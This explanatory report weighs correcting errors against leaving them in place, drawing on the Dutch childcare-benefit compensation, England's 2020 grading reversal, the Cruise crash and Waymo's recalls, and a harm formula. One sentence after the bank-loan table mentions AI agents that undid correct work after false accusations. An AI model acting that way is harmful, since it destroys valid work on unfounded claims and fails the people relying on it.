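A caseworker then assesses each case individually, going through the records year by year and listening to the parent's account. If the parent is a victim, the caseworker apologizes on the government's behalf. The state repays the benefit it wrongly took away, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for each half-year that the trouble lasted, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the progress report for the last months of 2025 by Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the repair.

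Leaving out interest and legal costs, a parent who lost €12,000 and had ten years of trouble would be due €12,000 for the loss, a quarter of that again (€3,000), and €500 for each half-year (€10,000). That makes €25,000, which the state raises to the €30,000 minimum. A parent who lost €40,000 over the same period would get €60,000. The half-years are counted up to the date of the assessment, so in principle the state pays €1,000 for every year it keeps a parent waiting. But if the first parent waits three more years, her calculated amount rises only to €28,000 and she still gets €30,000. Most victims are in a similar position, since 26,532 of the 43,674 whose assessments were complete received no more than the minimum.

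The average payment was €40,418, and the total was about €1.77 billion, excluding debt relief, later claims and the cost of running the operation.

The state also cancels recognized parents' debts to public bodies and pays off many of their overdue private debts. It had dealt with nearly all applications for this help by the beginning of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Without debt relief, compensation can go straight to creditors. The mother mentioned above got back almost €200,000 and had to spend all of it on debts, according to Van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*. Municipalities help with other problems, such as housing and health. Victims' children and former partners receive their own flat payments.

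A parent who suffered further harm, such as losing her job because of the demands to repay benefits, can claim for additional damage. The government now offers three routes for these claims and is closing a fourth.

| Route | How it sets the amount | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | The parent tells her story, and the foundation works out the damage from fixed amounts | About three months, after a wait in some regions |
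| MijnHerstel, the finance ministry's online desk | The parent lists the damage, and the same fixed amounts apply | About a month |
| Individual calculation, open since late September | Officials calculate the parent's own losses | No reliable estimate |
| Committee on Actual Damage, closed to new cases since February | Experts establish the actual loss in each case | About 900 parents a year |

On the two flat-rate routes, parents only have to make their losses plausible, not prove them, and officials largely assume that the reclaims caused those losses. But parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years have to explain why so small a sum did so much damage, unless they were living at or below the subsistence level, lost the benefit while their child was still in childcare, or waited at least a year for the authority to restore it.

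The individual calculation is for losses that the fixed amounts don't fit, such as a bankruptcy or high medical costs. It is also risky, because a parent who turns down the fixed offer can't go back to it. Suppose a parent turns down €50,000 because she thinks she lost €80,000. If officials accept that the reclaims caused only half of that loss, she gets €40,000. State Secretary Palmen warned in a letter (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026) that many parents would probably get less this way.

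### Years of delay

The individual assessments took until the end of 2025. Palmen's progress report shows how the queue developed.

| December | Parents who had applied | Assessments finished | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| 2024 | 69,251 | about 57,470 | about 11,780 |
| 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

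By the end, officials had recognized 43,753 parents as victims. More than a third of applicants had not been recognized, and victims had waited behind them in the queue. The flat €30,000 payment probably attracted some people with no valid claim. Officials received 277 objections from rejected applicants who had no children or had never received childcare benefit.

In January 2025 a committee led by Chris van Dam, a former member of parliament, warned that compensating everyone fully could take 15 to 20 years. It called the operation an "unclear and unworkable tangle", according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). The committee told the government to stop promising to restore victims' lives, because the government could not do it. It also said the finance ministry should stop scrutinizing every settlement, since the ministry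 was a party to the scandal. It proposed reducing the many routes for claiming additional damage to two, with SGH as the main one.

The government followed this advice in December 2025, but the queue had not shrunk by March 2026. By then, about 19,000 parents had claimed for additional damage and about 3,300 of them had received a settlement or a decision. Nearly 16,000 were still waiting, roughly as many as in December. Some of those parents may have joined just before the general deadline of 31 March.

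The foundation SGH is the main bottleneck. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needs to settle at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. About 1,000 parents had registered with SGH and heard nothing about a next step. If four in five of the 16,000 waiting parents use SGH, it will need about three and a half years to settle their claims at its September pace. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cite the newspaper *Trouw* as reporting that parents were waiting 180 days before anyone at SGH took up their claim.

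MijnHerstel is faster and uses the same rules, yet four in five parents choose SGH. The finance ministry had hoped for the opposite, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may not trust a desk run by the ministry that harmed them, or they may want somebody to hear their story. MijnHerstel's speed saves little time overall if most parents don't want to use it.

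Attempts to improve the repair have also slowed it. Palmen wrote in a second letter in March 2026 that the government had changed the rules on additional damage several times to help parents, and that some had then put off claiming because they expected a better route to open (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). She promised not to change the routes again. Objections also cause delay because some parents won't sign a settlement for additional damage until officials have dealt with their objection to the original assessment. About 7,400 parents had such an objection open in February. These objections need proper review, since officials had upheld 21% of those formally decided in full and another 16% in part.

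When an authority is late with a decision, courts can normally put pressure on it by making it pay the applicant for each day of delay. But in June 2026 the Council of State suspended these penalties for late decisions on additional damage because they were not speeding up the decisions. *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that two lower courts went on imposing them, arguing that parents would otherwise have no way to force a decision.

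The Council of State overruled one of those courts on 2 December. It kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027 and the deadline at the statutory two weeks, which it admitted was unrealistic. The benefits agency could not say how long it generally takes to decide a claim, so the judges had no basis for setting a realistic one. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) describes a situation with "only losers" and acknowledges that parents were losing effective legal protection.

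Their reasoning is sound if the agency has no spare staff, because a penalty then only moves one parent ahead of another and uses up officials' time in court. But it also means a court can do less for the people stuck in an authority's backlog as that backlog gets worse.

### Payments to parents who may not have been victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not really been victims. Its sources were seven people closely involved in the operation, along with internal e-mails and memos. At €30,000 each, these parents received at least €600 million, about a third of what the state awarded in the first stage.

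The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefits. The government counted stopping a benefit without first sending a letter as bias, because the parent had no chance to defend herself. When a parent said she had received no letter and officials found no copy, they had to believe her. Yet the authority had records of which letters it had sent and which replies it had received. A government audit confirmed this in early 2026 and found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy, according to NL Times. NRC's sources said that the politicians responsible had known about the records and blocked their use because they feared people would accuse the government of mistreating parents again.

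The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but replied that nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Palmen had given a fuller explanation in her March letter. In 2020 officials found that there was no central record of letters for the cases the fraud team handled manually, and assumed that the records of mass mailings were incomplete too. Staff later warned that it was implausible that so many letters had gone missing, and one warning mentioned information about letters sent in a certain period. According to Palmen, the first concrete report of a usable record came in the summer of 2024.

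She and NRC's sources disagree about what the politicians knew, but even if she is right, the warnings should have prompted a search. Her point about individual parents is stronger. Once officials had recognized somebody as a victim because of a missing letter, they stopped looking for other grounds, such as an excessively harsh demand for repayment, so some of the 20,000 may have been victims for a reason nobody investigated.

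The government will not ask for the money back unless a parent deliberately gave false information, or knew or should have known that she wasn't entitled to it. Like Australia's decision to validate past miscalculations in its welfare system, this leaves a known error in place. Recovering the money would mean sending tens of thousands of families an unexpected bill for €30,000 that many have already spent, which is much like what the tax authority originally did to them or their neighbours.

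The letter records will still count in some pending cases, including objections. A parent whose case is decided now may lose because of evidence that officials ignored when they paid someone in the same position three years ago. That is hard to defend as equal treatment, but ignoring reliable evidence in every future case would also be hard to defend.

### Believing parents or checking every file

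The government had a good reason to believe parents. Officials had wronged them by demanding proof and assuming the worst when it was missing, so asking for proof again would have repeated the harm. Believing parents is also faster than checking every file, which takes years, but it means paying some people wrongly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people apply, 600 of them victims, and each successful applicant gets €30,000. Officials can pay everyone within a year if they accept every claim without checking. Checking every file would cost €6,000 per file, and officials would finish 200 a year.

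| Method | Paid to people who were not victims | Cost of checks | Victims' waiting time, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | €12 million | €0 | 300 years |
| Check every file | €0 | €6 million | 1,500 years |
| Search the letter records, then check doubtful files | €3 million | €2 million | about 340 years |

Checking every file saves the state €6 million compared with believing every claimant, but it makes the victims wait a combined 1,200 years longer. The state therefore saves €5,000 for each extra year a victim waits, which is worthwhile only if a year's delay does the victim less than €5,000 of harm. The Dutch formula values a year of distress at €1,000, which would favour checking, but a family that loses its home while waiting has lost far more.

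The last row shows the result if a quick search of the letter records correctly flags 300 of the 400 unjustified claims as doubtful and wrongly flags 30 from victims. Officials pay the other 670 applicants in the first year and then check the 330 doubtful files. This costs less than either of the other methods and adds little to the wait. A search of the real records might have worked less well, because a recorded letter doesn't rule out other mistreatment. Even so, a search in 2020 would have cost little compared with the sums at stake.

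The government's approach combined the drawbacks of both methods. It assessed every file individually, which took until the end of 2025, but in many assessments it had already decided to believe the parent on the point that mattered. The individual assessments did recognize about 14,740 parents whom the quick check had not, a third of all recognized victims. It is unclear how many of them qualified only because of a missing letter, so this number doesn't measure how much injustice the slower method put right.

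The government could have shortened the wait further by paying quickly in the clearest cases and fully checking the claims of victims in danger of eviction first. A flat payment is easiest to justify when most applicants are victims and their losses are similar. Individual assessment makes more sense for the few with very large losses, such as the 1,864 parents awarded more than €90,000, because no flat sum the state could offer everyone would come close to covering their losses.

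### The rulings of 25 November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court held the state liable for harm to the three children of one victim. Over eight years the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, and she had lost her home twice. The state argued that it had accepted liability only towards the mother, and that the children had already received flat payments, which Van Arendonk reports as €8,000 for two of them and €6,000 for the third.

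The court agreed that the childcare benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so wronging her did not automatically make the state liable to her children. But it found that the state had also breached an unwritten duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires a government to weigh the interests of children affected by its decisions, and the state could have foreseen that reclaiming benefits on this scale would ruin a family that depended on the mother's income (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*).

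The judges called the case exceptional even for this scandal and stressed that the ruling doesn't cover all victims' children. They have not yet set an amount, partly because other problems in the family may have contributed to the harm, and they urged both sides to settle. Still, the ruling exposes a gap in the repair, because the state's main payment went to the mother, whose creditors got all of it, while the children who had grown up with the consequences received a few thousand euros each. If other children win similar cases, the operation will have to assess a new group while it is still behind on their parents' cases.

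The Council of State gave an interim ruling the same day about the label "intent or gross negligence". Parents who wrongly received this label can claim a separate payment. The agency had refused one woman's claim because it found no sign of the label in its systems, and she objected that she couldn't check this herself. In Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the court held that even when the agency finds no relevant documents, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has told it. The agency has ten weeks to investigate and decide the woman's claim again.

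The agency thus believed the parent when it couldn't find a letter, but believed its own systems when it couldn't find a label. Both rulings could add to officials' work, and on 3 December Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the state secretary about them in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### England's exam grades: a reversal within days

A government can reverse automated decisions much faster when it has a replacement ready. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in every subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then calculated grades with an algorithm, a statistical formula rather than a self-learning system. The formula used a school's results in earlier years and its current pupils' previous exam results to work out how many of each grade the school should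 get, then assigned the grades by rank. If a school was due two A grades in chemistry, the third-ranked pupil got a B, however good she was.

Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions for small classes, where past results were too few to be useful. Those predictions were usually generous, so private schools, which have more small classes, tended to benefit. On 13 August pupils received their A-level grades, which decide university places, and about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of grades at A or above rose from about 28% to 38%, compared with about 25% the year before.

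Pupils whom the formula had marked down gained most, and nobody's grade fell. Pupils didn't have to apply, prove anything or wait for a caseworker. The Dutch government had no list of correct decisions to replace the wrong ones, which had led to years of debt and lost homes. It could have returned all the reclaimed money automatically, but that would have included money it had been right to reclaim.

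The English reversal still moved some of the harm elsewhere. Universities had already begun to fill their places, and about 15,000 students now had the grades for a first-choice university that had turned them away. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but some popular courses were full, so universities asked students to wait a year, which left fewer places for applicants in 2021. Less selective universities lost students they had expected to teach. The exam company Pearson also delayed about 450,000 pupils' results for vocational BTEC qualifications the day before they were due, so that it could regrade them in line with the new policy.

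## Robotaxi recalls and the Cruise crash of 2023

A robotaxi sometimes has to correct a mistake before a person can review what happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over, as designed, to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise changed the software within weeks but never reopened its driverless service. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, has since updated its fleet several times to correct other faults, but its cars kept making similar mistakes after at least two of those updates.

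### The crash, second by second

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against the signal.

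| Seconds before or after the car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman entered the crosswalk. The car predicted that she would clear its lane in time and kept accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car lost track of her, apart from brief moments. |
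| −0.78 | She entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car sped up slightly. |
| −0.25 | The car began to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.78 | It stopped. |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the movement. |
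| 5.8 | The car registered the wheel slip as a fault and began to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It came to rest with her underneath. |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but Koopman disputes that the first impact was unavoidable. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. Braking immediately when she entered its lane would still have avoided hitting her, though a human driver could not have reacted that fast.

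### Why the car pulled over

A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. After a collision, a driverless car therefore tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Cruise had also drawn criticism because its stalled cars repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

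According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection program determined whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was after a crash. Its output was based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. On 2 October the program misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision, so the car pulled over.

The car had lost track of the woman before it hit her, and its bodywork hid much of her from its lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. An error about the car's location also helped cause it to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car finally stopped because of the slipping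 wheel, and the software still had not recognized that anyone was underneath. Without the slip, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before acting on its wrong diagnosis, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to correct theirs. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for such help, even if it blocks the road. If the Cruise car had waited, it probably wouldn't have dragged the woman, provided the assistants had judged the scene correctly.

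### What Cruise told regulators

The remote assistants, who were contractors, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. Cruise's own crisis team confirmed it at 3:45 the next morning. Later that day the company briefed several groups but did not give them all the same account.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|
| City officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
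| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | A video over a faulty internet connection, with no mention of the dragging. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. |
| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Reportedly a copy of the full video, but the meeting did not cover the dragging, and a written report left it out |
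| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of these discussions. Cruise's second written report to NHTSA, on 11 October, again omitted it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company wanted to regain regulators' trust. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

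The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said this was partly because of what it had failed to disclose. The concealment justified a wider withdrawal than the fault alone might have, because regulators rely largely on a company's own data to judge whether its cars are safe enough to keep running. They can't make that judgment if they can't trust the data.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's service

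Cruise kept its driverless cars running for more than three weeks after the crash. Its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Meanwhile, staff searched past driving data and ran simulations to find out how often something similar might happen. On 26 October they estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and Cruise halted the whole driverless fleet. Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. At that mileage, a fleet with the same fault could have such a collision once every 18 days to six months.

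On the morning of 3 October, Cruise could probably have told every car to stay still after any collision until a person had checked the cameras. This would have reduced the danger without waiting for the simulations or removing the service, though the cars would have blocked more lanes.

On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary after the impact. It would still have hit the woman, because the recall did not address why the car accelerated towards her or failed to keep track of her. Cruise also wrote in the filing that the fault could occur when a pedestrian is "positioned low on the ground", but a remote assistant's video had shown her on the car's hood first. If that description is too narrow, a car could pass tests with people lying in the road and still misjudge other collisions. NHTSA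 was separately investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024. That August, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covered 1,194 systems with older software, which could brake unexpectedly and be hit by a car following closely. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the new collision software was never properly tested in a public driverless service.

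### How a recall by software update works

US law does not require NHTSA to approve a car or its software before it goes on the road. A company that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it, and must notify owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the company refuses to act.

In a mechanical recall, such as one for faulty brakes, the manufacturer writes to owners, who are supposed to take their cars to a dealer for new parts, though many never do. The manufacturer regularly reports to NHTSA how many cars it has repaired. A robotaxi company usually owns its whole fleet, so there are no owners to notify, and it can send new software to every car. It may finish the update before it files the recall. The filing then serves mainly as a public record of the defect and the remedy, though the regulator can also hold the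 company to it if the problem returns.

The number of repaired cars is a much weaker measure of whether a recall worked when the repair is to software rather than brakes. Every car can have the update and still make the same mistake, perhaps for a reason the engineers didn't find, and the update can change how the cars behave in other situations. NHTSA therefore has to look at what happens after the update. If incidents continue, it can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

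A company can file a recall with an interim remedy before it has a final one. In a recall earlier in 2026, for example, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a fix. NHTSA accepted the filing but told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes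 treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove past the bus.

Together, the old feature and the new prediction method made cars pass school buses, though neither was meant to. Like Cruise's pullover, the feature was meant to keep the car from being a nuisance to others, but it made the car move when staying still was more important.

Waymo recorded the first such incident on 22 September, found the cause in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It released the update in stages, which limits the damage if an update is faulty but leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. Police had issued 12 citations by the end of the rollout, the last on 14 November. Waymo filed the recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from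 Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The November update could not have prevented this mistake, because the car had correctly stopped and asked for help. The case also weakens the argument for relying on remote assistants after a collision, although they are presumably wrong less often than a car that cannot detect what is underneath it.

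In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, the period after it is much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and spring 2026.

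Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 18 in the six school months after it, when the cars drove twice as far each month. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate per mile fell by three quarters. The real rate is unknown because NHTSA has not published its total count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and the police don't see every violation.

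### The freeway bar and the recalls of November 2026

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. In April 2026 its cars drove into construction zones near Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo halted freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might enter a construction zone because it failed to recognize it or because it put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard. From 16 June Waymo installed software to detect and avoid construction zones, and it later resumed freeway rides.

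*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Three more incidents followed on 9 November, when cars drove into a construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic.

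The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after the incidents in May. The bar will stay until Waymo shows that its new correction works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. In the earlier federal recalls, Waymo could install its remedy and keep driving, and NHTSA had to investigate if the incidents continued. California has instead put the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable after one failed repair.

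Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November. The other recall covered the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting fix for that problem, so it kept the cars off freeways in the interim.

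### How many injuries a pause might add

Taking robotaxis off the road removes the danger from their faults, but it can also lead to more driving by humans. Waymo calculates that by the end of June 2026 its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers.

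Waymo's total had been 220.6 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was driving about 16.9 million miles a month. If the whole fleet stopped, the number of extra injury crashes per month would be roughly

16.9 × (3.8s − 0.7)

where *s* is the share of Waymo's miles that human drivers would take over.

| Assumption | Crashes by human drivers | Waymo crashes avoided | Extra injury crashes per month |
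|---|---|---|---|
| Average human drivers take over every mile | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| They take over half the miles | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| They take over half the miles and crash half as often as average | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Under the first assumption, about three of the 52 extra crashes would cause serious injury or death. The number of people injured would be somewhat higher than the number of crashes. A full pause would reduce injuries only if human drivers took over less than about 18% of the miles, for instance because most passengers took a train or stayed home.

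The third row matters because Waymo compares its cars with an average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or very inexperienced. A passenger who can't get a Waymo may instead get a sober professional in a fairly new car. The calculation also comes from Waymo, and Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates say the company's data are incomplete. But an error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If human drivers took over every mile, a full pause would prevent injuries only if they crashed at less than a fifth of the benchmark rate.

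The 82% figure is also an average over past software and all kinds of driving. It can't show that the latest release is safe, since a single update introduced the school-bus fault, and it can hide poor performance in rare situations. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance.

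The figure is weakest as an argument against the November pause, because Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. If a tenth of its miles were on freeways and the same crash rates applied there, pausing those rides would add about five injury crashes a month. The real number is probably lower, because freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile and some passengers will still take a Waymo by a slower route.

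But construction workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, but that is a small sample. Even if one in four such incidents normally ended in a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 11. Because the fault had recurred and had no fix, the freeway pause looks justified, but stopping the whole fleet would probably have injured more people than it protected.

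A similarly narrow pause could have addressed the concern about school buses. Waymo drove about 1.8 million miles a month in Austin in the spring of 2026. Pausing there for four hours every school day would have cut about 12% of those miles, assuming its driving was spread evenly over the week. If human drivers had driven all of those miles instead, there would have been about two more injury crashes every three months, based on Waymo's own crash rates.

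## Deciding whether to correct an error or leave it in place

Correcting an error is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. A simple test compares the two. Correct now if

p × L × T > C + q × N

Here *p* is the chance that the error is real, *L* is the harm it does each day, and *T* is the number of days until a better fix is ready. *C* is the harm that correcting it now is certain to do, *q* is the chance that the correction introduces a new fault, and *N* is the harm that fault would do.

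Suppose a bank suspects that its new scoring program is refusing loans to people who could repay them. It can restore the old program today or wait 14 days for a tested repair. The bank estimates an 80% chance that the new program is making this mistake, which would do 10 points of harm a day. It estimates that restoring the old program would do 60 points of harm, with a 20% chance of another 200. The expected harm is 0.8 × 10 × 14 = 112 points from waiting and 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 100 points from restoring the old program, so the bank should restore it. If the chance of a mistake were 70%, the expected harm from waiting would be only 98 points, and the bank should wait.

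Few people can estimate *p* that precisely, so a decision that depends on the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 is unreliable. Containment often avoids the need for such precision. The bank could have staff check every refusal until the repair is ready. If checking adds 20 points of harm but removes three quarters of the rest, the total at *p* = 0.8 is 20 + 28 = 48, less than half the harm of either alternative.

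| Chance that the error is real | Wait for the repair | Restore the old program now | Check refusals until the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 100 | 23.5 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 100 | 44.5 |
| 0.8 | 112 | 100 | 48 |

With these numbers, containment is the bank's best choice when *p* is above about 0.19, and waiting is best below that. The AI agents that undid correct work after false accusations acted as if *p* were always 1.

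The table leaves out the resources needed for the tested repair. If restoring the old program would make the repair unnecessary, those resources count against both waiting and containment. At *p* = 0.8, containment would then remain the best choice only if they were valued at less than 52 points. The test also treats *C* as fixed, although *C* usually rises as people make plans around the error.

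### What the numbers leave out

The test counts a point of harm the same whoever suffers it. If leaving an error in place does one point of harm to each of 112 rich customers, and correcting it does 100 points of harm to one poor family, the test favours the correction. The test also doesn't account for consent. For example, the estimate that pausing every robotaxi would add injuries gives equal weight to an injured passenger who chose to get in and an injured pedestrian who had no say.

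Some rights should not be traded at all. A court shouldn't keep an innocent person in prison because a retrial would be expensive, no matter how many other people the money could help.

Irreversible harm is also hard to put into the formula. A delay that is sure to happen and counts as 100 points of harm has the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death valued at 100,000 points. The company can make up for the delay, but it can't bring someone back if it has underestimated the chance of a death. A better procedure is to rule out options that violate someone's rights, or that risk irreversible harm when a safer option exists, and then use the formula to compare the rest.

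Whoever estimates *p* and *C* may also have a stake in the decision. A company that would lose revenue by withdrawing a product has a reason to choose a low *p* and a high *C*. Outsiders can check for this by asking how far each estimate would have to change to reverse the decision.

### Correcting an error whatever the cost

Some people argue that certain errors should be corrected however much it costs. They say an authority that took money unlawfully has no right to keep it, and if returning the money is expensive, that is the authority's own fault. Accepting cost as an excuse would also reward institutions for wronging more people and for doing it longer, since both would make correction more expensive and so less likely.

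Correcting an error can harm people who had no part in it. If a welfare office moves thousands of staff to old cases, people applying for help today wait longer. An institution can also compensate the people it harmed without reopening every decision. That removes much of the incentive to leave the error alone, because the institution no longer profits from doing so. Compensation is not enough for someone with a wrongful conviction, though, so the argument for correcting errors regardless of the harm to others still holds for the gravest ones.

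### How US courts leave an unlawful rule in force

When a US federal court finds that a government agency has made a rule unlawfully, it normally vacates the rule, so it no longer applies. But since the 1970s, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has sometimes sent a rule back for repair and left it in force in the meantime. Slottje explains in the *Yale Law Journal* that this remedy arose from a concern that vacating a rule over a minor mistake could derail an important programme.

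In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the court set out two factors for deciding whether to vacate a defective rule or leave it in place while the agency reconsiders it. They are the seriousness of the rule's defects, and therefore how doubtful it is that the agency chose correctly, and the "disruptive consequences of an interim change that may itself be changed". Courts still presume they will vacate the rule. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this "the normal remedy", applied both factors and vacated the agency's decision.

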